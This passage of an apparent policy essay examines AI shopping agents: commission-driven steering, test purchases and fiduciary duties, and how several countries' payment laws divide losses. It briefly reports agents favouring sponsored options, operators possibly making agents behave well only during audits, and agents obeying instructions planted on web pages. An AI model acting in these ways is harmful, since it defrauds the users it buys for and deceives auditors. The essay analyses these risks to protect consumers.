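Disclosure in Ghana worked much better, probably because it gave customers a price to compare and, in some markets, a way to complain. A useful notice about the latte would therefore read "This café pays us 2 yuan per order. The same latte costs 14 yuan next door," rather than just "Sponsored," which leaves out both facts.

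The second half of that notice requires a record of the options the agent rejected. In Tang and colleagues' study, people who supervised an agent often overlooked all the options it had rejected. *Just Ask for a Table* reports that a short request for a table defeated sponsored recommendations in twelve models. A table puts the prices side by side, which may make a bad recommendation harder to justify.

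For each purchase, the agent could keep a shortlist with prices, commissions and its reason for rejecting each option, along with a copy of the text it relied on. If the café's false claim appears in that text, the agent was probably misled. If the text is accurate and the chosen café pays the highest commission, there is reason to suspect the operator. But a shortlist can't include a café that the agent never looked for, so the wallet would also need to log the agent's searches, and preferably get the prices from the sellers.

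The operator shouldn't control all of this evidence. AP2 allows the company that runs a shopping agent to also provide the approval screen and the payment credentials. Sellers may also send the agent special offers and suggestions for more expensive products, which it is supposed to pass on to the user. A company in all of these roles could favour a seller and then decide how to present the choice to the user. *ChatGPT Can't Sell (And That's Probably a Good Thing)* (2026) recommends separating the roles, with a neutral assistant for the buyer and an openly commercial agent for the seller. Super-app hosts would find this separation awkward, because they earn money from sellers while offering agents to buyers.

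### Independent test purchases

Test purchases don't depend on the operator's records. Annan's auditors found overcharging by posing as ordinary customers, and auditors could test agents the same way. *TourMart* (2026) offers a tool for auditing AI travel agents that steer customers towards options that earn commissions, though it has so far been tested only with Qwen and Llama models and without human participants.

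Suppose an auditor finds two cafés that sell equivalent lattes at the same price and distance, but only one pays a commission. The auditor asks the agent for a latte 100 times. An agent with no preference would choose the commission-paying café about 50 times, give or take 10 by chance. If the agent chose it 83 times, which would match Grok 4.1 Fast's rate for sponsored flights, the result would be very hard to explain without a preference for that café. A result of 55 could easily be due to chance, and confirming such a slight bias would take many hundreds of requests. The test needn't cost much, since the auditor can usually stop before paying.

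The auditor should repeat this test with many pairs of cafés, because in any single test the agent might prefer the paying café for its reviews or its place in the list. The test accounts should also resemble different kinds of customer, because models in the flight study treated rich and poor users differently. The operator mustn't be able to recognise the test accounts, or it could have the agent behave well only during tests.

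The auditor also has to know which café pays a commission, so disclosing commissions may help auditors more than the users it is meant to inform.

### A duty of loyalty

A duty of loyalty would legally require the operator to put the user's interests ahead of its own when its agent acts for the user. Financial advisers and lawyers often have such duties. The Capitol Forum's *An Old Fix for a New Kind of Salesman* argues for holding AI agents to this fiduciary standard. It expects companies to object that their systems are too opaque for anyone to guarantee loyalty, and replies that this would be a reason not to deploy them. That reply is persuasive for agents that can spend money unsupervised, but less so for an agent that only drafts a shopping list.

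A more difficult objection is that loyalty is vague. A user may prefer the more expensive café because it is closer or has better coffee, and an honest agent can guess wrong. Checking each statement for accuracy wouldn't show whether the agent is loyal either, since an accurate and balanced answer can still steer the user, as *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026) points out.

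A more practical test is whether the agent would have made the same choice if no seller had paid. The operator could rerun a sample of past requests without the commissions or any instructions about them. If the agent then chose the 14-yuan café much more often, the operator would need to explain the difference. Outsiders would find it difficult to run this test without access to the system, so the duty would need to include a right of inspection.

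Such a duty wouldn't have to ban commissions, which may pay for agents that users get for free. But a percentage commission can still reward the operator for the worse choice. If every café pays 3 per cent, the operator earns 0.57 yuan from the 19-yuan latte and 0.42 yuan from the cheaper one. A fixed fee of half a yuan per order would remove that incentive, though the operator would still prefer the user to buy something.

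The operator would need a duty of care as well as a duty of loyalty, because an agent can be loyal to the user and still believe a café's lie. The duty of care could require the agent to check with the 14-yuan café before believing a competitor's claim that the café had closed.

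## Who bears the loss, the user or the payment provider

Agents will sometimes pay the wrong café even when their operators take their duties of loyalty and care seriously. If nobody can get the money back, the user or a company has to bear the loss. Under most payment laws, which of them bears it depends on whether the user authorised the payment and whether the user was careless. These tests work well for a stolen card, but much less well for an agent that had permission to buy something else.

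A company that refunds a user may later recover the money from another company, but that makes no difference to the user.

### China's law and Alipay's terms

Article 57 of China's E-Commerce Law, in force since 2019, makes the payment provider bear the loss from an unauthorised payment unless it can prove that the user was at fault. So if a thief steals an agent's access token from the agent company's server and spends 500 yuan, the provider should bear the loss. Users must keep their passwords safe and report problems promptly. Once a provider knows about an unauthorised payment, it must act immediately or bear any further loss.

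Article 57 doesn't help users with payments they approved, including most payments they were deceived into making. Article 55 is more promising for an agent's mistakes, because it requires the provider to compensate a user for an error in a payment instruction unless the provider can prove that it did not cause the error. In Ouyang's example, where the agent turns "transfer 200" into two million, the instruction clearly contains an error. If the provider also runs the agent, as Alipay does with Abao, it would struggle to show that someone else caused the error. If another company runs the agent, the provider might well avoid liability.

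Article 55 also requires users to check the amount and the recipient before sending a payment instruction. A user can't do that if the agent pays on its own, and the law doesn't specify the consequences.

The Chinese convention on agent payments adds the principle that whoever provides the payment service is responsible for it. According to *严防越权支付行为，探索建立KYA机制！智能体支付应用自律公约正式出台* (张, 2026), this gives members primary responsibility for the security of the user's account, payments, money and data. Members must also stop agents from overspending or moving money without authority, so the principle seems to cover payments that exceed an agent's authority as well as theft. But "primary responsibility" means a duty to keep the money safe, and the convention doesn't clearly entitle a user to a refund when a provider fails in that duty.

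By contrast, Alipay's own terms treat whatever the AI helps to complete as the user's own operation, at the user's risk, according to Jia. Alipay's AI Wallet does give users a record of what their agents have paid for, Chen reports in *China's Alipay Launches World's First Personal AI Wallet for Agentic Shopping*.

The AI Wallet clause resembles an older one in the fingerprint-payment agreement of 支付宝 (Alipay's Chinese name), which says that a user can't revoke an instruction given by fingerprint and is solely responsible for the result. That is fairly reasonable when the user has seen the price and touched the sensor, but the AI Wallet clause applies much the same idea to purchases that the user may not have seen.

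Alipay also compensates users voluntarily. In 2005 it promised to repay users' losses in full, under the slogan "You dare to use it, I dare to compensate", and it has since extended its compensation promise to AI payment. This should reassure users who worry about theft, but it is less reassuring about an agent's mistakes, because if Alipay treats a mistake as the user's own operation, there is no theft to compensate.

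### Whether the Chinese positions conflict

When an account is stolen, the law, the convention and the compensation programme all put the loss on the provider. The AI Wallet clause would conflict with them only if Alipay used it to treat a thief's instructions as the user's. A court would probably not allow that, because China's Civil Code makes a standard contract term void if it unreasonably removes the liability of the company that wrote it.

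The convention and the AI Wallet clause conflict over payments outside the user's mandate. Suppose a user sets a limit of 200 yuan and their genuine agent spends 1,900. Under the convention, the provider should prevent this, while the AI Wallet clause leaves the user with the risk. Article 55 supports the user if the provider caused the error. The provider might cite Article 48 of the same law, under which a contract made through an automated system binds the party using the system. But that article mainly supports the seller's right to keep the 1,900 yuan, and doesn't settle whether the provider should have let the payment through.

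The convention also requires members to sign an agreement with each user that clearly sets out responsibilities. The AI Wallet clause is clear, but it predates the convention by about three months, so Alipay may have to revise it. A fairer version would leave the user responsible for orders within the limits and make Alipay responsible for letting through orders that break them.

Other companies face the same uncertainty. When the convention came out, Wang Pengbo, an analyst quoted by Du, said the market still had no consensus on how to divide responsibilities or deal with losses.

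### India's rules from January 2027

India's central bank, the Reserve Bank of India (RBI), issued new rules on 24 June 2026 limiting customers' liability for payments made from 1 January 2027. *RBI Issues Amendment Directions on 'Review of Framework of Limiting Customer Liability'* (2026) lists seven versions of the rules, each for a different type of bank. None covers wallet companies that aren't banks, so a super-app user's protection may depend on whether the money came from a bank account or from a balance in the app.

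The Reserve Bank of India's directions for local area banks (2026) divide losses by cause:

- If the bank was negligent, it reverses the whole payment, even if the customer never reported it.
- If the failure lay elsewhere in the system, such as with a payment app or a phone company, the customer gets everything back by reporting the payment within five calendar days. After that, the bank's own policy decides.
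- If the customer was negligent, the customer bears the loss up to the time of the report, apart from some compensation for small losses.
- The bank bears any unauthorised payment made after the report.

Customer negligence includes sharing a PIN, downloading a malicious app and ignoring a specific warning that a payment is probably a scam, and the bank has to prove it. Economic Laws Practice's *RBI Tightens Customer Protection Framework for Fraudulent Electronic Banking Transactions* (2026) describes a case where this burden of proof mattered. Thieves had taken over a customer's phone number and stolen about ₹3.8 million. Applying the older rules, the Bombay High Court held that a one-time code did not prove the customer careless and made HDFC Bank repay the money.

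Compensation for small losses is new. It is for individuals, including sole proprietors, who lost no more than ₹50,000 through their own negligence. They must report the fraud within five days both to the bank and to the national cybercrime portal or helpline, and the bank must accept that the loss is genuine. Each person can claim only once in a lifetime, and the scheme covers only frauds in its first year. The payment is

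compensation = min(0.85 × net loss, ₹25,000)

where the net loss is whatever remains after any recovery.

A customer who reads a one-time code to a caller and loses ₹40,000 receives ₹25,000 in compensation, because 85% of the loss is ₹34,000 and exceeds the cap. The customer bears the other ₹15,000. If the bank first recovers ₹15,000 from the thief, the net loss falls to ₹25,000 and the compensation to ₹21,250, so the customer gets back ₹36,250 in total and bears ₹3,750. The central bank's examples give the same final result if the recovery comes after the compensation.

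The same ₹40,000 loss can end very differently:

| What happened | Customer gets back | Customer bears |
|---|---|---|
| The bank's security failed | ₹40,000 | Nothing |
| A payment app's security failed, and the customer reported it on day 3 | ₹40,000 | Nothing |
| The same, reported on day 10 | Depends on the bank's policy | Depends on the bank's policy |
| The customer gave away a code and reported the theft on day 3 | ₹25,000 | ₹15,000 |
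| The same, reported on day 10, or a second claim | Nothing guaranteed | Up to ₹40,000 |
| The customer willingly paid a fraudster posing as a seller | Probably nothing | Probably ₹40,000 |

The average UPI fraud reported from April to November 2025 was about ₹7,600, so a typical victim who qualifies should get the full 85 per cent. The scheme only covers losses up to ₹50,000, so a victim who loses exactly that much can get ₹25,000, but one who loses a rupee more gets nothing from it.

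### What the final Indian text leaves out

The last row of the table matters most, because India's central bank says most payment fraud consists of payments people are deceived into making. The Reserve Bank of India's March draft for small finance banks (2026) expressly covered a customer "tricked into willingly sending money to a scammer". The final text for local area banks covers unauthorised payments, payments made with credentials a fraudster obtained, and payments approved under coercion, but leaves out the customer who was simply tricked. Fox Mandal's *RBI Revises Customer Protection Framework for Fraudulent Transactions* (2026) gives the same definition for commercial banks.

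Economic Laws Practice reads the new definition more broadly, as covering impersonation and other kinds of manipulation. That reading is hard to reconcile with the deletion. A fraudster who advertises a cheap laptop isn't using coercion, unlike one who threatens a victim with arrest.

India's rules may change again. On 29 October, the Supreme Court said that banks that fail to exercise due diligence should compensate victims of digital fraud (The New Indian Express, *Banks must compensate digital fraud victims for loss if due-diligence failure established*, 2026). It also asked the central bank to make such compensation mandatory and to require a pause on suspicious payments (Bishnu J, *Supreme Court pushes for bank compensation for digital fraud victims*, 2026). A victim who was tricked would still have to show that the bank had failed to exercise due diligence.

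Another change between the draft and the final text may help people who use agents. The draft counted a payment as authorised if it was made under a mandate by "a previously authorised third-party registered with" the bank. An agent linked to a bank account could easily fit that description, even when it bought the wrong thing. The final text drops this definition and defines an unauthorised payment as one the customer did not authorise, and it includes payments caused by a failure elsewhere in the system.

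A user could therefore argue that an agent company's faulty software is such a failure, and claim a full refund within five days. The user wouldn't need to find a fraudster, because the directions treat every unauthorised payment as fraudulent. A bank might answer that the user chose the agent and the payment system worked perfectly. The directions don't mention AI agents, and the user's argument is untested, but it seems reasonable.

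Five days may be too short for someone who isn't watching the agent. Banks must text customers about payments above ₹500 but can choose whether to do so for smaller ones. They must also email customers who have given an email address, though these emails are less useful if an agent sorts the customer's inbox.

### The American rule on access devices

In the United States, the Electronic Fund Transfer Act of 1978 and its Regulation E limit what a consumer can lose through unauthorised payments from a bank account. The limit is $50 if the consumer reports the problem within two business days of discovering it, and $500 if they report it later. A consumer who waits more than 60 days after the bank statement can face unlimited losses. The bank must prove that a payment was authorised.

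An exception applies to access devices, meaning cards, codes and other ways into an account. If a consumer gives one to another person who then exceeds the authority given, the consumer is liable for the payments until they tell the bank that the person no longer has permission. For example, someone who lends a nephew a debit card for groceries is liable if he also uses it to buy a television.

The Consumer Bankers Association's *Agentic AI Payments* (2026), a white paper from a trade group for US retail banks, warns that the exception may also apply to AI agents, which would make consumers liable for their agents' mistakes. Suppose a user gives an agent a debit card number and asks for headphones under $100, and the agent spends $900. If the exception applies, the user bears the whole $900, but would lose at most $50 if a thief had spent the money and the user reported it quickly.

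The association gains if banks don't have to pay, but it presents the question of who pays as a gap in the law and doesn't answer it. There are several arguments against the banks' reading of the law.

Regulation E defines a person as a human being or an organisation, so a software agent isn't one. A bank can argue that the user gave the card to the company that runs the agent, which counts as a person. That argument works for a shopping agent on a company's server, but not very well for an agent that runs on the user's own computer.

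A one-time credential might also fall outside the exception. The regulation describes an access device as something the consumer can use to start a payment. If the bank issues a credential directly to the agent for one purchase, the consumer never had it and arguably couldn't have given it to anyone. This argument would be stronger if the bank had agreed to check the consumer's limits and then ignored them.

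The official commentary on Regulation E treats a payment as unauthorised if someone obtained the access device from the consumer by fraud or robbery. This should protect a user who linked a fake agent. If a thief takes a genuine agent's token, the user didn't give it to the thief, so the exception for access devices that users hand over shouldn't apply. But if a dishonest seller misleads a genuine agent, the seller may never obtain the access device, and the user has a much weaker claim that the payment was unauthorised.

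The comparison with the nephew also fails after the purchase. A consumer can usually ask a relative for the money. People at the association's symposium doubted that many consumers could pursue small claims against agent companies, because of the legal costs and because most online services require arbitration and bar class actions. The user would then bear the loss from a $900 mistake, even if the agent company was plainly at fault.

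### Cards and voluntary protection

US law limits a credit cardholder's liability for unauthorised use to $50, but use by someone with "actual, implied, or apparent authority" doesn't count as unauthorised. The Consumer Bankers Association considers it unclear at best whether cardholders give an agent that authority when they let it shop for them.

The association doesn't expect the government to settle these questions soon and suggests that payment networks write their own rules. This has worked before, when the big card networks voluntarily gave cardholders more protection than the law requires, including no liability for unauthorised payments. American Express now offers protection for agent purchases, subject to exclusions. This could help with out-of-mandate payments, where the law may leave the loss with the user. However, exclusions limit what voluntary protection covers, and a company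 can change them. Cardholders have particular reason to check how the protection treats vague requests, because the agent and the user are most likely to disagree about those.

An agent might also choose a payment method with less protection. The association expects some agents to use new networks, including ones based on stablecoins (digital tokens tied to a currency such as the dollar), because they cost less than cards. An agent told to find the lowest price could save the user $3 on a $300 purchase but give up the user's right to a refund. A user who wants that protection would have to specify the payment method in the mandate.

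### The British rule and the five kinds of failure

The United Kingdom has gone furthest in protecting people who were deceived. Since 7 October 2024, providers have had to reimburse most consumers whom fraudsters tricked into making a bank transfer, up to £85,000 per claim. A provider can deduct up to £100. It can also refuse to reimburse a customer who was grossly negligent, which requires much more than an ordinary lapse, unless the customer's vulnerability made the fraud harder to resist. A customer who lost £400 would therefore normally bear at most £100, or 25 per cent, compared with 37.5 per cent in India's ₹40,000 example.

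The rule doesn't cover card payments or disputes with a genuine seller over poor goods. It also requires that someone deceived a consumer. If a fake shop deceives an agent that pays on its own, a provider could argue that nobody deceived the account holder.

The table shows who would probably bear the loss under each country's main rules, leaving aside voluntary promises.

| Kind of failure | China | India, from 2027 | United States, bank account | United Kingdom |
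|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised | Provider, unless it proves the user's fault | Bank, with a share for a careless customer | Bank above $50, if the user reports quickly | Provider, unless the user was grossly negligent |
| Deceived | User | User if simply tricked, shared if coerced or if a fraudster obtained a code | Usually the user | Provider, for bank transfers up to £85,000 |
| Out-of-mandate | Disputed between the convention and Alipay's terms | Unclear, with an argument for a full refund | User, on the banks' reading | Unclear |
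| Misled-agent | Unclear, and harder for the user if the agent kept to its limits | Unclear | Unclear, and probably the user if a seller lied | Unclear, because the rule concerns deceived consumers |
| Regretted | User | User | User | User |

The law is clearest for the failures at the top and bottom of the table. The two in between are specific to agents, and no country's rules settle them. A user who proves that someone stole the agent's token may therefore have a stronger claim than one who proves that the agent ignored a limit, although neither user is at fault.

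### The argument for making providers pay

A legislator who wanted to fill those gaps could simply make providers liable. The usual argument has three premises:

1. Providers can prevent losses more cheaply than users can.
2. Providers can spread the remaining losses over many customers.
3. Providers will invest in prevention if they bear the losses.

If all three hold, provider liability should reduce the total loss and also keep any one user from being ruined by it.

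The premise about prevention is strong for theft and fairly strong for deception. No customer could have added a face check to GCash or banned collect requests on UPI. In the UK experiment with a mock banking app, a better design prevented most payments to the scammer.

The case for making the payment provider bear the loss is weaker when the agent makes a mistake. A provider can enforce a limit of 200 yuan or refuse to send an insurance premium to a private individual. But it can't tell that the user wanted a hot latte, and it hasn't read the web page that misled the agent. The company that runs the agent can do more about both problems. In a super-app, the payment provider may also run the agent, so the case is much stronger for Abao spending from Alipay than for an unknown developer's agent spending from a bank account.

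If providers had refunded all the UPI fraud reported in 2024–25 and spread the cost across all UPI payments, it would have come to about five paise (a twentieth of a rupee) per payment. Even twice as many claims would have cost only about 11 paise per payment. Somebody would still have to fund the refunds, and UPI earns very little on most payments, but the amount is small.

Providers can also buy insurance. 众安保险's policy for WeChat Pay accounts can be bought by WeChat's payment company. It excludes losses caused by the policyholder's gross negligence, so the payment company would still have a reason to be careful.

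Losses from agent errors may be harder to spread than losses from theft, because many errors can happen at once. If a faulty update makes an agent order 60 yuan of unwanted coffee for each of a million users on the same morning, the losses total 60 million yuan. An insurer that is willing to cover small, regular losses from stolen passwords may not want that risk, or may charge a lot to cover it.

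A provider's incentive to invest in preventing fraud depends on how much of the loss it bears. In India's ₹40,000 example, the customer's bank contributes only ₹2,941 of the compensation, and the central bank pays most of the rest. If a new check cost ₹5,000 for each such fraud it prevented, it would prevent a ₹40,000 loss each time, but the bank would save only ₹2,941 and so lose money on the check. The check would be worth buying if the bank bore the full loss.

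The Indian scheme is therefore much better at helping victims than at motivating banks. The Reserve Bank of India seems to know this, since it said in *RBI Issues Draft Amendment Directions* (2026) that it aimed to raise the banks' share and reduce its own after the first year.

### Evidence from the United Kingdom

The British rule is the best available test of the argument, because it made providers pay for losses they had previously refunded only in part. The Payment Systems Regulator reported that victims got back 88 per cent of eligible money in the first nine months. In 2023, under a mostly voluntary system, they got back about two thirds of their losses. The two figures don't cover exactly the same payments, but the improvement for victims is clearly large.

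The rule's effect on fraud is harder to measure. According to UK Finance, the banks' trade body, cases of people being tricked into making payments fell by 20 per cent in 2024, and losses fell by 2 per cent, to £451 million. The rule was in force for less than three months of that year, so it can't have directly caused most of the fall, but banks knew about it well in advance and may have prepared. In the first half of 2025, cases were 8 per cent lower than a year earlier, but losses were 12 per cent higher.

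The later fall in fraud that Frontier Economics credits particularly to the rule is good evidence for the investment premise. It isn't conclusive, because at about the same time banks gained the power to hold suspicious payments, and some of the fraud may have moved to cards, which the rule doesn't cover.

False claims are even harder to count. A customer might send money to a friend, report a scam and share the refund. Providers can reject such a claim if they detect it, but otherwise it appears in the statistics as an honest claim. A low rejection rate could therefore mean either that very few customers lie or that providers fail to detect many who do.

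The risk of false claims is probably greater for agents. A customer needs an accomplice with an account to fake a scam, but a user who regrets an agent's purchase can pass it off as outside the agent's mandate just by claiming to have asked for something else. A provider can easily check that claim if it keeps the original request, so liability for agent errors would work much better with a reliable record of what the user authorised.

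### Voluntary compensation in super-apps

Several payment companies, including Toss and GCash, have voluntarily compensated theft victims. Toss also moved the affected payments into its safer app, as the investment premise would predict. But these companies also wanted to keep customers' trust, and they would probably have fixed an embarrassing weakness regardless of who bore the loss.

The KT case shows that having to compensate victims may not give a company enough reason to prevent losses. KT repaid its subscribers 243 million won, less than half a per cent of its fine. Protecting thousands of small base stations could easily cost more than those refunds, so a company that expected only to refund victims might reasonably have left the stations unprotected.

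Voluntary compensation also tends to be for theft, which is rare and has sympathetic victims. Those cases are weak evidence of whether a host would refund thousands of people whose agents bought the wrong item. Alipay's AI Wallet clause suggests that at least one host would prefer not to promise such refunds.

### Whether refunds make users careless

The main objection to provider liability is that people will take less care if they know they can get their money back. They might read out security codes, ignore warnings or give an agent far more freedom than it needs. Providers would then cover the losses by raising fees for everyone, including careful customers.

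Making providers liable could still reduce fraud even if it made users somewhat more careless. If liability led providers to prevent 30 per cent of frauds, carelessness would have to increase the number of frauds by about 43 per cent to cancel the benefit, since 0.7 × 1.43 is about 1. That is a large change in behaviour for people who would still have to report the fraud, wait for the money and often feel foolish.

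American experience suggests that carelessness caused by refunds is manageable for ordinary payments. Regulation E doesn't let a bank increase a customer's liability because the customer was negligent, even if the customer wrote the PIN on the card. Electronic payments flourished anyway, and the Consumer Bankers Association itself credits the legal protection with giving people the confidence to use them. The card networks then removed even the $50 of liability that the law allows. They probably wouldn't have done so if refunds had made cardholders very careless. Cardholders may still be less careful than they would be without the protection, but the networks found the cost worth paying.

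The objection is even weaker when the payer has been deceived. A victim who believes that a caller is from the bank doesn't think about refunds, because the payment seems genuine. The objection applies better when someone suspects a scam and pays anyway. British law covers this case with the exception for gross negligence, and Indian law treats ignoring a specific warning as negligence.

The worry that guaranteed refunds make users careless is more serious with agents. Anthropic's testers and Yan's participants often approved things they should have refused, but neither study compared them with people who had something to lose, so the effect of a guaranteed refund is unknown. A user could plausibly stop reading confirmations if the provider will fix any mistake.

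Leaving a small part of the loss with the user would help, but Britain's £100 deduction is too large for most of an agent's mistakes. It makes sense for a fraud that costs thousands, but the user would end up paying for nearly every wrong coffee, pair of shoes or bag of groceries. India's 15 per cent share suits small errors better, since the user would bear ₹90 of a ₹600 grocery mistake. But the once-in-a-lifetime limit would work badly for shopping, because a user who claimed ₹510 for groceries could not claim up to ₹25,000 after a serious theft.

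The user's share of the loss could also depend on how specific their permission was. Someone who authorised two named concert tickets from the official seller has been careful, and could get a full refund if the agent bought something else. Someone who told an agent with a 5,000-yuan limit to "get whatever the house needs" could bear a tenth of the loss if the agent interpreted this badly. Neither should pay anything towards a purchase above their limit, because the provider could have blocked it with a simple check.

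## How companies share the loss

A payment provider that refunds a user may be paying for another company's mistake. The host may have let a fake shop into its super-app, a phone company may have delivered the text message that started the fraud, or a developer may have released an agent that follows any instructions it reads. Even if the user has no claim against the provider, one of these companies may owe the user compensation.

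Companies can divide such a loss in three main ways. Under a fixed order, a set company pays first, and sometimes others pay after it in a set order, regardless of who was at fault. Under a breach rule, each company has a list of duties, and any company that failed to perform one pays. Under a control rule, the company that controlled the step that went wrong pays.

According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *The Next AI Frontier*, the US bank that issued a card generally refunds an unauthorised payment first. It can then pass the loss to the seller's bank, and through that bank to the seller, unless the seller can show that the cardholder authorised the payment. In Britain, when someone is tricked into making a payment, the sending and receiving banks each pay half of the refund. This gives the receiving bank a reason to look for fraudsters' accounts.

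Suresh explains in *Agentic commerce liability is still being written* that, under card network rules, the issuing bank generally carries the fraud risk if an agent has identified itself properly. But no network rule clearly assigns the loss when an agent misunderstands the user or buys the wrong item. Suresh works for Worldpay, which processes payments for sellers and lobbies on their behalf, so it has an interest in who bears these losses.

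### Singapore's order of responsibility

Singapore combines a fixed order with listed duties. Its Shared Responsibility Framework, in force since 16 December 2024, covers losses from phishing. Banks and large e-wallet companies come first, telephone companies second and customers last. Fintech News Singapore describes the main duties:

| Company | Main duties |
|---|---|
| Banks and large e-wallet companies | Impose a 12-hour wait after risky steps such as logging in to an e-wallet on a new device; send immediate alerts about new payees, higher limits and similar changes; offer a "kill switch" at any hour |
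| Banks, after a further six months | Watch for accounts that are emptying quickly, then block the payment until the customer confirms it or hold it for 24 hours |
| Telephone companies | Accept bulk texts only from authorised senders; block other sources; filter out texts with known malicious links |

Suppose a text message leads a customer to a fake bank website, and thieves then take S$5,000. If the bank failed in any of its duties under the framework, it pays the full amount, even if the telephone company also failed. If only the telephone company failed, it pays the full amount. If both met their duties, the customer bears the loss but can still try mediation or go to court.

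This is easy to apply, because a log can show whether the bank sent an alert or imposed the 12-hour wait. But it is also blunt, because a telephone company that let through thousands of malicious texts would pay nothing to victims whose banks had also failed in their duties.

When the authorities proposed the framework, they knew of no other country that had included telephone companies in a scam reimbursement scheme, Malay Mail (2023) reported. Singapore's telecoms regulator, IMDA (2023), justified including them by calling them "supporting infrastructure providers". An agent's developer arguably plays a similar part, since it never holds the money but can let a fraudster reach it. A legislator could therefore add developers to the order on the same principle.

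The framework, however, covers only unauthorised payments that follow digital phishing in which the fraudster impersonates a genuine organisation. It excludes payments that victims made willingly, such as those in investment and romance scams, and fraud involving phone calls, malware or card payments. According to the *Written Reply To Singapore Parliamentary Questions On The Shared Responsibility Framework* (2026) from MAS, the country's central bank, victims made or authorised the transfer themselves in 79 per cent of scam cases in the first half of 2025, so the framework could help in at most 21 per cent of cases. The framework would probably not cover an agent that obeyed planted text, because nobody would have tricked the user into revealing a password.

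The authorities don't seem to have published how much companies have paid under the framework. The closest figures come from the Financial Industry Disputes Resolution Centre, an independent body that mediates between customers and financial companies. *Fraud, scam claims against S’pore financial firms rise for third year* (Chor, 2026) reports that the centre received 1,515 fraud and scam claims in the year to June 2026, and that customers accepted a settlement in 63 per cent of the claims it completed. These figures don't separate the framework's cases from others, and a settlement doesn't mean that a company breached a duty. One 74-year-old woman who had sent about S$1.2 million to scammers accepted 10 per cent from her bank, which denied liability.

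In 54 per cent of the claims, customers had found payments they didn't recognise and couldn't explain. These customers may struggle to show that phishing was the cause, as the framework requires. The problem could be worse with agents, because the user may not have seen any of the pages or messages that led to the payment.

### Duties for platforms and marketplace hosts

Singapore's framework doesn't make online platforms share losses, and the country relies on fines instead. CNA's *MHA proposes giving police powers to order banks, telcos to share information* (2026) describes a bill that would raise fines for designated online services that don't comply with the Online Criminal Harms Act. Parliament has since passed it, according to CNA's *Police get powers to order banks, telcos to share info* (2026). A large fine may make a platform more careful, but it doesn't repay the victim or the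 bank.

In November 2025, negotiators for the European Parliament and the European Union's member states agreed on new payment services rules. Under these rules, if someone tells an online platform about fraudulent content, the platform fails to remove it, and a payment provider then has to refund a victim, the platform must reimburse the provider. Companies get well over a year to prepare after the final text takes effect, so the rule did not yet apply at the end of 2026 and has produced no payouts.

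The rule has two weaknesses for users of agents. A fake shop that opened yesterday has probably attracted no reports, so its host would owe nothing. The platform's liability also depends on the provider having refunded the user, and a provider may refuse if a genuine agent made the payment. But agents could make such a rule more effective by immediately reporting planted text they spot on a shop's page, because the host could not claim ignorance after that.

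Australia's Scams Prevention Framework, which became law in February 2025, relies on broader duties. It is aimed first at banks, telephone companies and certain digital platforms, including social media and messaging services. They have to take reasonable steps to prevent, detect and disrupt scams. Victims don't get an automatic refund, but they can seek compensation from companies that failed to take these steps. If several companies failed, they can share the loss.

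Whether a company took "reasonable steps" is much harder to check than whether it applied a 12-hour wait. A company can't meet the standard just by completing a checklist, but a victim may need expert evidence to show that the company fell short. The duties also depend on the government designating each industry and writing detailed codes for it, so it is too early to judge the law by how much compensation victims receive.

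Article 38 of China's E-Commerce Law makes a marketplace host jointly liable with a seller if the host knows, or should know, that the seller is violating consumers' rights and doesn't take the necessary measures. The user can then claim the whole loss from the host, and the host has to pursue the seller. This is useful when the seller has disappeared. For goods and services that affect life or health, a host may also be liable if it failed to check the seller's qualifications. Regulators can fine hosts that break these rules up to 2 million yuan, which is small for a company like Tencent.

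The words "should know" make Article 38 stronger than the European rule. A user could point to warning signs that nobody had reported, such as 50 new shops with the same photographs and bank account. A super-app host might reply that it isn't a marketplace and only provides the technology that mini-programs run on. That reply would be weak if the host's own agent had found and recommended the shop.

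In Malaysia, e-wallet companies that fail to implement the central bank's preventive measures must compensate scam victims in full within seven working days, according to The Star's *Negligent e-wallet providers must compensate scam victims within seven working days* (2026). The deadline matters because a long investigation can leave a victim without money for rent or food.

### Liability that follows control

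All these rules have trouble with a company that nobody has given a duty, and most agent developers are in that position. An Indian proposal deals with this by making liability follow control. Vaughn (2026), in *India Eyes AI-Driven UPI Payments as NPCI Weighs Agent Protocol*, describes how it would divide responsibility:

- Banks would answer for failures to authenticate the user.
- Payment service providers would answer for errors in carrying out the payment.
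- Sellers would answer for misrepresenting what they sell.
- AI providers would answer for payments outside the user's authenticated instructions.

The user wouldn't have to work out whose system had failed before getting redress.

Vaughn doesn't say who proposed this four-part division, and it has no known official backing. The article's byline calls Vaughn a "Forkast mind", which suggests that an AI system wrote the article. NPCI hasn't confirmed the division, and Business Standard reported that liability was still an open question when NPCI postponed its agent protocol.

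Ravid makes a similar argument in *When Your AI Spends Your Rupees, Who Is Responsible?*, writing that "liability should follow power". The organisations that designed, deployed and benefited from an agent's authority would answer for its foreseeable failures. Users would deal with one company, and the others would settle with it without involving the user. This rule is broader than one based only on control because it includes organisations that benefited. It could reach a host that earned a commission on the sale, even if another company had built the agent.

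Nirav Kamdar, the chief technology officer of Amazon Pay, said in Business Standard's *BFSI Summit* (2026) that the customer could be responsible for a mandate without proper safeguards. If the customer gave clear consent and the agent went beyond it, he said, the regulated company behind the agent could bear the loss. A New York enforcement attorney said that AI providers should pay when their software exceeds its instructions, according to PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026).

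There is therefore some agreement about payments outside the user's mandate, even from an executive whose company might have to pay. Assigning the loss is harder when an agent is misled. If a user allows up to 600 yuan for shoes and a fake shop tricks the agent into spending 500, the payment may be within the user's instructions. Under the Indian proposal, the blame would then fall on the seller, a criminal who has probably disappeared. The proposal also gives no role to a marketplace host, which is a serious omission for a super-app.

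Several companies often share control, too. One may supply the language model, a second may build the agent from it, and a third may decide which shops the agent can visit. The three layers that Davidovic and Tourpe propose would help separate some of these roles. If the agent proposed the wrong payment, its developer controlled the step that failed. If the proposal broke a recorded limit and still went through, the payment provider controlled that step. But the layers don't show whether the agent or the host should have recognised a fake shop.

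### What the agent's developer may owe

European product law looks like a promising way to recover losses from the developer. The EU's new Product Liability Directive expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product, and makes developers liable without proof of carelessness if a defect in their product causes harm. Member states must make it part of national law by 9 December 2026, and it applies to products that reach the market after that date.

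A product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts are to consider factors including how the company presents the product, how people can be expected to use it, whether it keeps learning after sale, and its cybersecurity. An agent that follows instructions hidden on any web page could well be defective, since developers know about prompt injection and a shopping agent has to read strangers' web pages.

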